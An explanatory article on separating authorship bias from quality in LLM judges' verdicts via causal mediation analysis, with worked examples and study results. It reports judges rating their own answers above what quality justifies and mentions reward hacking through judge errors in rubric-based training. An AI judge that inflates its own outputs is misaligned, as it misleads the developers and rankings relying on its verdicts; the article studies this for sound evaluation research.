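# Separating authorship bias from output quality in the verdicts of LLM judges: causal mediation analysis

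## How a model grader can confuse who wrote an answer with how good it is

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares answers, which may come from people, other models or the judge itself. Judges often rate their own answers above the rest, a tendency that researchers call self-preference. Part of this preference can be deserved, because the judge's answers may be better, so only the part that quality does not justify counts as bias.

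Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for splitting the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. For LLM judges, the methods split the effect of authorship (which model or person wrote the answer) on the judge's verdict, with the answer's quality as the intermediate variable.

### What judges do and where their verdicts go

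A judge receives a question, one or more answers and an instruction about what to look for. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies these arrangements by how many answers the judge sees at once (one, two or a longer list) and by whether it returns a score for each answer, a ranking or a selection of the best. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, compared the two most common formats. Comparing answers in pairs requires a number of judgments that grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring answers one at a time scales better, but the judge may miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

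A newer format is the rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that the judge checks for each answer. A criterion can be as mechanical as "use no commas" or as loose as "use a suitable tone with a worried patient".

The verdict format limits what a judge can express. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in five formats. A scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only about 7 to 12 equally used levels, because the judges mostly kept to multiples of five. With a plain accept or reject, two or more answers tied for first place on 77 to 78 percent of the prompts. Such ties could easily hide a slight bias towards one author. In comparisons, judges also react to the order of the answers. One of the judges, shown the same answer twice as if it were two answers, called a tie only 42 percent of the time. The usual remedy is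 to run each comparison in both orders.

People use LLM judges despite these defects because human grading is slow and expensive, and the judges agree with people fairly well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

The most visible use of verdicts is to compare models in benchmarks and rankings. Developers also use them to filter training data. A judge scores a large pool of candidate answers, and the developer trains a new model on the top fraction. Verdicts can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions that have no simple answer key. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided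 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, two large Chinese models, describe similar criteria in their training or data pipelines.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward formula that shows how a judge's error can enter training. Each criterion in the rubric has a weight, positive for virtues and negative for faults. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the virtues the judge marks as present and the faults it marks as absent, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. Suppose a rubric has two virtues with weights 5 and 3 and one fault with weight −2. An answer that has only the larger virtue and is free of the fault should receive (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly marks the smaller virtue as present, the reward rises to 1.0, and training rewards the answer for a virtue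 it lacks.

Such ticks do sometimes depend on who wrote the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check. When an answer had failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50 percent more likely to mark it as met if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted model scores by up to 10 points. This figure is less firm, because the judges' verdicts were compared with a majority vote among five of the tested judges, one from each model family. According to Pombal and colleagues, that comparison makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

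### What a 70 percent win rate can mean

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If its answers were better on exactly those 70 questions, every verdict is correct. If they were better on only 50, at least 20 of the verdicts in its own favor are wrong. If they were better on 60, at least 10 are wrong. The win rate is 70 percent in all three cases, so it can't by itself separate bias from quality.

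Knowing how many wins the judge's own answers deserve would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because errors can cancel out. If those answers deserve 70 wins, the judge could wrongly deny them ten and wrongly award them ten others, and the total would still be 70. A wrong verdict in the judge's own favour doesn't prove favouritism either. The judge may be lenient with every model, which is why Pombal and colleagues compare how far a judge overrates itself with how far it overrates unrelated models. The question may also be too hard for the judge, so that its verdict is a guess.

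In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For three of the judges, the table gives the share of competing answers that each judge placed below its own, and the share that its answers would have beaten according to the average rank from the other seven judges. The second share is calculated from the published gaps in rank, with one place equal to a seventh of the comparisons because each answer has seven competitors.

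| Judge | Win rate of its own answers, by its own ranking | Win rate of the same answers, by the other judges' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | about 86% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | about 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | about 20% |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first by a wide margin, so its high raw win rate is not by itself evidence of extreme bias toward its own answers. Qwen 3.5 122B has a low raw win rate, yet it still placed its weak answers higher than the other judges did. Gemini 3.7 Flash has the least remarkable raw win rate of the three but the largest gap between the columns. Ordering the three judges by the left-hand column alone would therefore have been misleading. The right-hand column is an imperfect baseline, because the other judges are also language models and may share preferences, and the physicians' review of the answers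 was still incomplete when the paper appeared.

The same confusion arises with family preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from models of its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families with a common measure of this bias, which subtracts a judge's support for other families from its support for its own. The result had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers, so the measure mostly reflected quality rather than bias.

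### Early reports, 2023 and 2024

Researchers noticed self-preference as soon as they began to use LLM judges widely. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges gave to six models with the win rates from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data. They concluded that they could not determine whether the bias existed. A controlled test would have required rephrasing one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

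*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) more systematically studied an older kind of automatic grader, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to each word. Twenty of these graders scored summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections, and they tended to give higher scores to summaries from the model they were built on. This is close to what one would expect from the method, since a model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability. The models also differed considerably in ability, which made it hard to hold the quality of the summaries constant.

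A year later Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave the term a stricter sense: a judge rates its own text higher although human annotators consider the texts equally good. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between summaries, and drew an inference that needs no human labels. If two judges shared one standard, and GPT-4 put 60 percent confidence in its own summary against GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should put 40 percent in its own. For each pair of judges the two figures added up to more than 100. So the judges disagreed, and in their own favour. That still leaves an innocent reading open, because two judges with honestly different ideas of a good summary, each writing to its own idea, would produce the same excess. (The paper's better-known experiments, on whether judges recognise their own text, bear on why the preference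 arises.)

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first circulated in 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on pairs of answers, one from GPT-4 and one from another model. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5 percent of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they had preferred the other model's. However, a single vote is a noisy measure of quality. GPT-4 had won about seven of every eight votes, so some of the few it lost may have been close calls, or mistakes by the voter that the judge was right to disagree with.

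None of these studies could determine the cause from win rates, because the answers they compared differed in both authorship and quality.

### The causal diagram

One thing is a cause of another if changing it, and letting everything that depends on it change too, would alter the other. Here the outcome is the verdict. The arrows in the diagram below run from cause to effect:

- authorship → quality → verdict
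- authorship → stylistic trace → verdict
- stated author → verdict
- the judge's competence on the question → verdict
- the judge's competence on the question → quality, but only when the judge is also the author

Quality means how well the answer meets the criteria the judge must apply. The stylistic trace is everything else in the text that depends on its author, such as habits of length, layout and phrasing. The judge gets both from the same words, and it can respond to the trace even when quality has not improved. Zheng and colleagues showed this by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padding each one with reworded versions of the list's items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 wrongly preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9 percent.

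Whether a feature of an answer counts as quality or style depends on the grading criteria. Wataoka and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4's opening remark is part of the answer's quality if the criteria include candour about a model's limits, but it is only a matter of style if they cover just the usefulness of the list.

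The stated author is whoever the judge is told wrote the answer, whether or not that is true. It has its own arrow in the causal diagram because it reaches the judge from outside the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that, when quality was matched, labelling work as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it. Many studies withhold the names, which removes this arrow but leaves the author's stylistic trace in the text.

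Competence is the least obvious part of the diagram. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 models as both authors and judges on tasks with known answers. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. Suppose a model wrongly calculates a sum as 17 and later, as judge, prefers 17 to the correct 19. This looks like favouritism, but the model would have preferred 17 whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise this objection to earlier measurements, because a judge is most likely to be confused on the questions it answered badly itself.

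Quality is a mediator in this diagram, a variable through which authorship affects the verdict. The stylistic trace is another mediator, on a path that bypasses quality. Competence is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. When the judge grades its own work, its competence affects both the quality of the answer and the verdict, so simply comparing verdicts at equal quality can still give misleading results.

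A counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different. Some counterfactuals are easy to produce with language models. To learn what verdict the judge would have given if a rival had answered the question, a researcher can have the rival answer it and show the judge the result. The difference between that verdict and the verdict on the judge's own answer is the gap to be explained. To separate the part of the gap that comes from quality from the part that doesn't, the researcher also needs an answer by the rival to the same question that is exactly as good as the judge's own. This counterfactual is harder to obtain. Such an answer may not exist, and if it does, someone has to establish that the two are equally good without relying on the judge.

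## The effects to be separated: total, direct and indirect

Statisticians have a notation, which comes from epidemiology, for an answer written by one model but exactly as good as another's, even though such an answer may never exist. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) sought to separate the direct effect of an exposure on a disease from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) addressed the problem for causal diagrams and gave the effects their usual names.

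One of Pearl's examples closely resembles the case of LLM judges. An employer hires men and women at different rates. The applicants' qualifications may differ, the employer may treat equally qualified applicants differently, or both. In court only the unequal treatment matters. Pearl quotes a 1996 US ruling in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In the case of LLM judges, the judge corresponds to the employer, authorship to gender, and the quality of the answer to qualifications.

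### The notation

Let Y be the verdict, 1 if favourable and 0 if unfavourable, and let Q be the quality of the answer. Y(own) is the verdict the judge would give if it had written the answer to a question itself, and Y(other) is the verdict it would give if the other author had written it. Q(own) and Q(other) are the quality the answer would have in each case. Y can also be written with both authorship and quality specified, so Y(own, good) is the verdict on a good answer written by the judge. Y(own, Q(other)) is the verdict on an answer written by the judge that is as good as the other author's answer to the same question would have been. E[…] is the average over all questions.

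The four effects are then:

- **Total effect:** E[Y(own)] − E[Y(other)]
- **Controlled direct effect** at a quality level q: E[Y(own, q)] − E[Y(other, q)]
- **Natural direct effect:** E[Y(own, Q(other))] − E[Y(other, Q(other))]
- **Natural indirect effect:** E[Y(own, Q(own))] − E[Y(own, Q(other))]

The controlled direct effect sets every answer to one quality level, such as "good", and changes only the author. The natural direct effect also changes only the author, but it keeps each answer at the quality the other author would have produced for that question. The natural indirect effect keeps the judge as author and changes quality from the other author's level to the judge's. An answer by the judge with the quality the judge would have produced is the judge's actual answer, so Y(own, Q(own)) equals Y(own). Adding the natural direct and indirect effects cancels the term they share, Y(own,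 Q(other)), and leaves the total effect.

According to Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, Robins and Greenland originally called the natural direct and indirect effects the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. Pearl preferred "natural" because the mediator keeps the values it would naturally have had. There is no controlled indirect effect because, although a researcher can block the path through quality by holding quality fixed, there is no variable to hold fixed that would block only the direct path.

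The term E[Y(own, Q(other))] is hard to estimate because it combines what happens under one author with what happens under the other. Researchers can sometimes produce such a combination directly. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in language models, with individual neurons as the mediators. They gave a model a sentence about a nurse, changed "nurse" to "man", and recorded how the odds of "he" against "she" shifted. To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in place and set a neuron to the value it had taken when the sentence said "man". Researchers can't set quality this way because it isn't a value stored inside the judge, so estimating the natural effects of authorship requires assumptions. The next section examines these assumptions and two related kinds of effect, interventional and separable, that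 need weaker ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge grades answers one at a time. Its own answers are good 70 percent of the time and the other author's 50 percent of the time. The chance of a favourable verdict depends on both author and quality:

| Author | Bad answer | Good answer | Share of answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other author | 0.30 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Judge's own | 0.45 | 0.75 | 70% |

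Suppose also that these chances are the same for every question, and that we know exactly which answers are good. Then we can calculate all the effects from weighted averages.

The judge approves of its own answers at a rate of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.66 and of the other author's at a rate of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50, so the total effect is 0.16.

If the judge's own answers had the other author's quality, half of them would be good, and their approval rate would be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.60. This is 0.10 above the other author's actual rate, so the natural direct effect is 0.10. The natural indirect effect is the remaining increase from 0.60 to 0.66, which is 0.06.

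The controlled direct effect is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 on bad answers and 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 on good ones, so this judge favors its own answers mostly when they are bad. The natural direct effect is the average of the two, weighted by how often the other author's answers are bad or good, which gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

### The other way to split the total

The calculation could equally start by changing quality. With the other author still in place, raising the share of good answers from 50 to 70 percent brings the approval rate to 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58, so the indirect effect is 0.08 instead of 0.06. Changing the author as well raises the rate from 0.58 to 0.66, so the direct effect is 0.08 instead of 0.10.

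Both splits add up to the total effect of 0.16. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows that the total always equals the indirect effect under one condition plus the direct effect under the other. Pearl's indirect effect, defined with the reference author in place, is 0.08 here, and his direct effect is 0.10. These come from different splits, so they sum to 0.18 instead of 0.16.

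The discrepancy of 0.02 is an interaction between authorship and quality. Being good raises an answer's chance of approval by 0.40 if the other author wrote it but by only 0.30 if the judge did, so the judge distinguishes less sharply between good and bad answers when they are its own. This difference of −0.10 applies to the extra 20 percent of answers that are good under the judge's authorship, which gives −0.10 × 0.20 = −0.02. A three-part split reports the interaction separately, as 0.10 direct, 0.08 indirect and −0.02 interaction. A two-part split includes it in either the indirect effect (0.10 + 0.06) or the direct effect (0.08 + 0.08).

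The share of the gap attributed to the quality of the judge's answers depends on which split is used. It is 0.06/0.16, or 38 percent, under one split and 50 percent under the other.

Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, regards the lack of a unique split as a serious problem and compares several finer ones. The finest has four parts, which in the example are 0.15 for the direct effect on bad answers, 0.08 for quality alone, −0.05 for the interaction on the half of answers that would have been good anyway, and −0.02 for the interaction on the extra good answers. Lee prefers to merge the two interaction terms, which gives 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.07. Of the two-part splits, Lee favours the one that keeps interaction out of the indirect effect (0.08 + 0.08 here), but notes that this preference flips if treatment and control change places. A drug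 trial has an obvious baseline in the untreated group, but a comparison of two language models has none, so it seems better to report both splits, or the interaction by itself, than to defend one split as correct.

### Which figure to use

The choice is easier with a practical question in mind, because each figure describes a different change to the judge or to the answers.

| Practical question | Effect | Value |
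|---|---|---|
| How far ahead of its rival will the judge place its own model? | Total effect | 0.16 |
| How much would the rival gain if the judge treated the rival's answers as it treats its own? | Natural direct effect, at the rival's quality | 0.10 |
| How much would the judge's model lose if the judge treated its answers as it treats the rival's? | Natural direct effect, at the judge's own quality | 0.08 |
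| How much would the judge's model lose if its answers were only as good as the rival's? | Natural indirect effect, authorship set to own | 0.06 |
| How much would the rival gain if its answers became as good as the judge's? | Natural indirect effect, authorship set to other | 0.08 |
| How much more likely is a bad answer to be approved if it is the judge's own? | Controlled direct effect on bad answers | 0.15 |
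| How much more likely is a good answer to be approved if it is the judge's own? | Controlled direct effect on good answers | 0.05 |

The right correction depends on whether the judge should be as strict with itself as with others, or as lenient with others as with itself. Someone who runs a public ranking and suspects that the judge's model has an inflated score wants the first, and should subtract 0.08 from that score, which leaves a gap of 0.08 between the models. The rival's developer, who complains that the rival's score is too low, wants the second and has a case for adding 0.10 to it, which leaves a gap of 0.06.

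For filtering training data, the controlled direct effect on bad answers is probably the most useful figure. This judge would let through 45 of every 100 bad answers it wrote itself, compared with 30 of every 100 by the other author. An average over good and bad answers would understate the problem. The controlled effects also apply to a new batch with a different proportion of good answers, provided the judge's approval rates for each author's good and bad answers stay the same.

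### What "direct" means when the judge sees only text

The employer in Pearl's example may meet the applicant, so gender can affect the decision without going through the application. A judge in blind grading sees only the text, so authorship can affect the verdict only through the text. If two authors wrote the same answer word for word, the judge's verdicts could differ only through random variation between runs. With the whole text as the mediator, the direct effect would therefore be zero by construction.

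In blind grading, then, a "direct" effect of authorship can only mean one that doesn't pass through quality. It is the effect of the stylistic trace, the features of the text that the judge responds to but the grading criteria don't count. Its size therefore depends on what the researcher has included in quality.

Blinding, often treated as a cure for this kind of bias, works only if the judge has no other indication of authorship. In Pearl's hiring example, a law forbidding employers to ask about gender would leave only the indirect effect of gender, provided employers could not infer it some other way. An LLM judge usually can infer authorship, from the stylistic trace.

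The two direct channels, the stated author and the stylistic trace, need separate definitions. The effect of the stated author is the difference between the judge's verdicts on the same text when the prompt attributes it to the judge and when the prompt attributes it to someone else. Quality can't differ, because the words are identical. The effect of the stylistic trace is the difference in verdicts when the real author changes, with quality held fixed and the name withheld. When a study shows the true names, the direct effect includes both channels plus any interaction between them (a name might influence the verdict more when the style fits it).

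Each channel can work without the other. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the judges saw answers without names and were told not to guess who had written them. They still placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher, on average, than the other seven judges placed the same answers, so the gap did not depend on names. Naming the authors, on a subset of 200 questions, reduced the gap by 0.094. The 1.22 gap is not one of the four effects, because it compares different judges on the same answers, and part of it may reflect honest disagreement about what a good medical answer is.

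Chae and colleagues instead removed the stylistic trace by asking ten models to choose 20 story constraints from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no model contributed its own wording. In blind grading, self-preference practically disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. When the researchers then added labels, scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 under "your own selection" and about 4.5 under "another language model". *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) used a less explicit label, changing only the filename of a human-written document. The remaining bias was weaker and did not consistently favour one side.

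The direct effect also includes cases that few people would call favouritism. For example, a judge might overrate long answers from every model and also write long answers itself. Its own answers then get an advantage that their quality doesn't justify, which counts towards the direct effect of authorship even though the judge would give the same advantage to any other model that writes long answers. The definition also covers a judge that recognises its own work and promotes it, so further experiments are needed to tell the two apart.

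### Where quality ends and style begins

Researchers have to choose a mediator based on theory, because the data don't show which one to study. Imai and colleagues give the example of parents who decide to have a child vaccinated against flu, where the outcome is whether the child later catches it. A virologist would be interested in the antibodies as the mediator. A social scientist might choose the consent form, because parents who read about the risks may skip the second dose.

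With LLM judges, the grading criteria take the place of the theory, and they often leave unclear whether clarity, formatting and tone count towards quality. Suppose that "good" in the worked example means only "correct", and that headings raise the chance of a favourable verdict by 0.10, whoever wrote the answer and whether or not it is correct. The judge uses headings in 80 percent of its answers and the other author in 20 percent, and each author's rate is the same for correct and incorrect answers. This difference in the use of headings gives the judge's own answers an advantage of 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

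If headings are only a matter of style, the natural direct effect remains 0.10. If the criteria ask for a clear layout and headings provide it, the 0.06 due to headings counts as an effect of quality, so the direct effect falls to 0.04 and the indirect effect rises from 0.06 to 0.12. On correct answers, the direct effect changes from 0.05 to −0.01, so the judge now appears slightly biased against its own correct answers. The answers and verdicts are the same in both analyses, which differ only in whether they count headings as quality or style.

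Real criteria leave plenty of room for such moves. Ansari and colleagues asked their judges to score accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Verifiability was defined as how easy the response is to verify. An answer that puts each claim in its own bullet point, with a source beside it, is easier to check than a long paragraph making the same claims, so at least some formatting seems to belong to quality here. Longer answers will often score higher on completeness. The study's main measure also used overall rankings, which the judges did not have to base on the five scores. "Clinical judgment" was the only standard for those rankings, and it is hard to say whether it covers a reassuring tone, which would clearly count under a criterion that required a suitable tone with a worried patient.

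Chae and colleagues go further and argue that style and quality are inevitably conflated in generated text. This is too pessimistic when the criterion is something like "the program passes its tests", since comments don't affect whether a program passes. Their argument is more plausible for essays or medical advice, where an explanation can be clear because of its wording, and we can't determine by measurement whether that wording counts as style or quality.

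Defining quality as whatever the judge likes makes bias impossible by definition, while defining it as a short checklist turns every reasonable preference outside the checklist into bias. It is sensible to settle the criteria before looking at the verdicts and, where a feature such as layout is in dispute, to give the estimate both with and without that feature in the definition of quality. In the example, that would mean reporting a direct effect between 0.04 and 0.10 instead of a single number.

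### What it means to change the author

Swapping the model that answers a question changes many things at once, because two models can differ in knowledge, training data, answer length, willingness to refuse, how often they use lists and much else. The total effect is still well defined, because it is the effect of the whole swap. But a sentence like "the judge is biased against the other author" implies that the author as a whole is the cause, when the verdict may depend on one habit that a small change to the prompt would remove.

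The natural direct effect also depends on the comparison author, even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. If the four chances of approval from the example are kept but the other author is replaced with a weaker one, whose answers are good only 20 percent of the time, the effect rises from 0.10 to 0.13. It rises because the comparison includes more bad answers, where the judge favours itself most. Against a strong author with 90 percent good answers, the effect falls to 0.06. Two studies of the same judge could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two and both be correct.

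"Own" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the same model, an earlier version of it or any model from the same company. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge grade its own outputs, so their comparison is between model families, and their results don't directly measure how a judge treats its own text.

Research on discrimination has faced these problems for longer. Keith, Rice and O'Connor, in *Text as Causal Mediators* (2021), consider whether justices of the US Supreme Court interrupt advocates more or less often because of the advocate's gender. They propose to estimate natural direct and indirect effects, with aspects of the advocate's language as the mediators. Their treatment is also a bundle, because gender involves a name, a voice, an appearance, a life history and other people's expectations. They distinguish seven versions of the treatment that a researcher might mean. An experiment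 could feasibly change the name on a brief, but changing a person's gender from birth would also change their education and career, which makes it unclear what the comparison holds constant.

They also warn against reading the direct effect purely as bias, and they doubt that style and content separate cleanly. The direct effect includes everything that the measured aspects of language don't capture, and some of that may not be bias. An effect that runs through language may also be unfair, for example if justices interrupt people who speak hesitantly and women have learned to speak that way in court.

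An LLM judge is easier to study than a justice in some respects. A researcher can show the judge each answer as often as necessary and attach any name to it, but nobody can repeat an oral argument with a different advocate before justices unaffected by the first hearing. In the courtroom, though, the justices see and hear the advocate, so gender can affect their decision other than through the advocate's words. A researcher who measured those words perfectly could identify this direct effect as the part of gender's effect that the words didn't explain. In blind grading, authorship can affect the verdict only through the text, so the researcher has to divide the text into what the judge should reward and what it shouldn't.

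## The assumptions that identify each effect, and which of them a model grader breaks

In the worked example, the judge's own answers would have had an approval rate of 0.60 at the other author's quality. No experiment produced that number. It was a weighted average, which gave the right answer only because the example supposed that the approval rates were the same for every question. Pearl's mediation formula is the general version of this calculation:

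E[Y(own, Q(other))] = Σ E[Y | own, q, x] × P(q | other, x) × P(x), summed over all q and x

x stands for whatever the researcher records about a question before anyone answers it, such as its topic. For each kind of question, the formula takes the judge's average verdict on its own answers at each quality level q and weights it by how often the other author reaches that level. It then averages over the kinds of question. Everything on the right-hand side is observable if the researcher can measure quality. Equating it with the left-hand side, which is not observable, requires four assumptions.

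### The four assumptions

The list comes from Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*.

**Consistency** means that the verdict we see on an answer with a given author and quality is the one the judge would have given if someone had set the author and quality to those values. Imai and colleagues point out that this fails if the outcome responds differently to a mediator value that someone assigned than to the same value when it arose naturally. A judge might well respond differently to an answer that was right from the start and one that an editor corrected, even if both count as good, because the correction may leave a clumsy join that the judge dislikes. A score of 7 out of 10 can also describe either an accurate but incomplete answer or a complete answer with one error, and the judge may treat these differently.

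**Overlap** (Nabi and Benkeser call it positivity) means both authors produce answers at every quality level used in the calculation, on every kind of question. If the judge's model never writes a bad answer about geography, nobody can observe how the judge treats its own bad geography answers.

**Sequential ignorability** consists of two assumptions. First, within a kind of question, the choice of author must be unrelated to how good the answers would be and how the judge would respond to them. Second, among one author's answers to one kind of question, quality must be unrelated to how the judge would respond to an answer of any fixed quality. So no unrecorded factor may affect both an answer's quality and the judge's verdict.

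**Cross-world independence** concerns two situations that can't both occur for the same answer. The quality that the other author would reach on a question must be independent, given x, of how the judge would treat its own answer of a fixed quality. Imai and colleagues include this in the second step of sequential ignorability, while Nabi and Benkeser list it separately.

Identifying the total effect requires only consistency and the first step of sequential ignorability. The controlled direct effect also requires the second step and overlap at the fixed quality level. The natural effects require all four assumptions.

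### Why randomising authorship is not enough

The first step of sequential ignorability is easy to satisfy with language models, because a researcher can have both authors answer every question. This is even better than randomly assigning one author to each question. But nobody has randomised quality, so the second step is not guaranteed to hold.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the gap with an experiment on 136 students, who watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether the second report made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order. They randomized which report each student saw, but not how much the student cared about order. Conservative students may have cared more about order and also had more sympathy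 for the Klan, whichever report they watched.

With a judge, competence can play the same role as ideology in that experiment. Suppose half of the questions are easy for the judge's model and half are hard, and that the judge has no bias, so the approval rates below apply to both authors.

| Questions | Judge's own answers that are good | Other author's answers that are good | Approval of good answers | Approval of bad answers |
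|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both authors write good answers half of the time. The judge approves 66 percent of its own answers and 50 percent of the other author's, the same rates as in the earlier example. A researcher who ignores question difficulty will find that the judge approves 86 percent of its own good answers and 70 percent of the other author's good answers. For bad answers, the rates are 46 percent and 30 percent. The mediation formula then gives a natural direct effect of 0.16, the whole gap, although the true direct effect is zero. This happens because the judge's good answers are mostly on easy questions, where it can recognise a good answer, and its bad answers mostly on hard questions, where it guesses.

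Applying the formula separately to easy and hard questions gives the correct answer of zero. This requires knowing which questions are hard for this judge, and a general label such as "graduate level" may be a poor guide. The error also depends on the comparison author, and would disappear if the same questions were easy and hard for that author to the same degree. Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between solving problems and judging them, which suggests that some confounding of this kind is likely in practice.

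### Why the cross-world assumption is different

Even if nothing confounds quality and verdict for either author, estimates of the natural effects can still be wrong. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the size of an indirect effect depends partly on whether the individuals (here, questions) whose mediator changes most are also the ones whose outcome responds most to the mediator.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a medical example. Knee replacement may improve quality of life partly by letting people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows people down if they keep their natural knee and causes unpleasant scars if they have surgery. The gene affects quality of life but not walking speed among surgical patients, while among the rest it affects quality of life only through walking speed. Neither group shows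 any confounding, yet the gene connects walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, and the mediation formula requires those two to be independent.

Something similar could happen in the worked example. Suppose half of the questions call for a table, and the other author, which is poor at tables, gives good answers to 20 percent of those questions and 80 percent of the rest. The judge gives good answers to 70 percent of each kind. It approves 65 percent of its own bad answers that contain a tidy table and 25 percent of those without one. These two rates average to the 0.45 in the original example, so a researcher who doesn't record which questions call for a table will see the same data as in that example.

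But the other author's bad answers fall mostly on table questions, where the judge is most lenient towards its own answers. If we give each of the judge's answers the quality that the other author reached on the same question, the approval rate is 0.66 instead of 0.60. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.16 instead of 0.10, and the natural indirect effect is zero.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) shows why ordinary experiments can't detect this failure. A researcher would have to assign someone to one treatment, record the mediator, and then assign the same person to the other treatment with the mediator set to the recorded value. This requires what Robins and Greenland called a crossover trial without carryover effects, which is impossible when the first treatment can't be undone, as with knee surgery.

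It is hard to say in general how large an error the failure causes. Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example under 327,680 combinations of parameters they considered plausible. With a yes-or-no outcome, the formula's direct effect was always within about 0.04 of the true one, but the relative error reached almost 70 percent. An error of 0.04 would matter for most of the effects in the worked example.

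### What is easier with a judge than with people

A judge can grade each answer in a fresh session with no memory of the others, so putting the same question to both authors comes close to an ideal crossover trial, which medicine can rarely run. The comparison can still be biased, for example if both answers appear in one prompt or the provider updates the model partway through.

The stated author is the easiest case, since a researcher can attach any name to any text. If the stated author is the treatment and the whole text is the mediator, the troublesome cross-world term is the judge's verdict on another author's text labeled with the judge's own name, which a researcher can obtain by attaching that false label.

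Chae and colleagues observed this condition directly. They crossed the true source of each selection of story constraints with the stated source, which gives four combinations, and collected 4,800 verdicts from ten judges. Under the label "your own selection", the judges' average scores for their own selections and for other models' differed by 0.01 on a seven-point scale. A small difference was expected, because they had paired selections to which the judge gave similar scores in blind grading. The cross-world problem disappears for the stated author because the researcher can measure all four combinations and compare the averages.

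It returns if the researcher wants to know why the label matters. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) studies surveys in which people choose between invented candidates for mayor. American respondents who learn that a candidate is Black tend to assume the candidate is a Democrat, so an apparent effect of race can be an effect of party. A judge that sees its own name on an answer could similarly treat the name as evidence that the answer is probably correct, which is a different fault from favouring its own answer when the answer's quality is already known.

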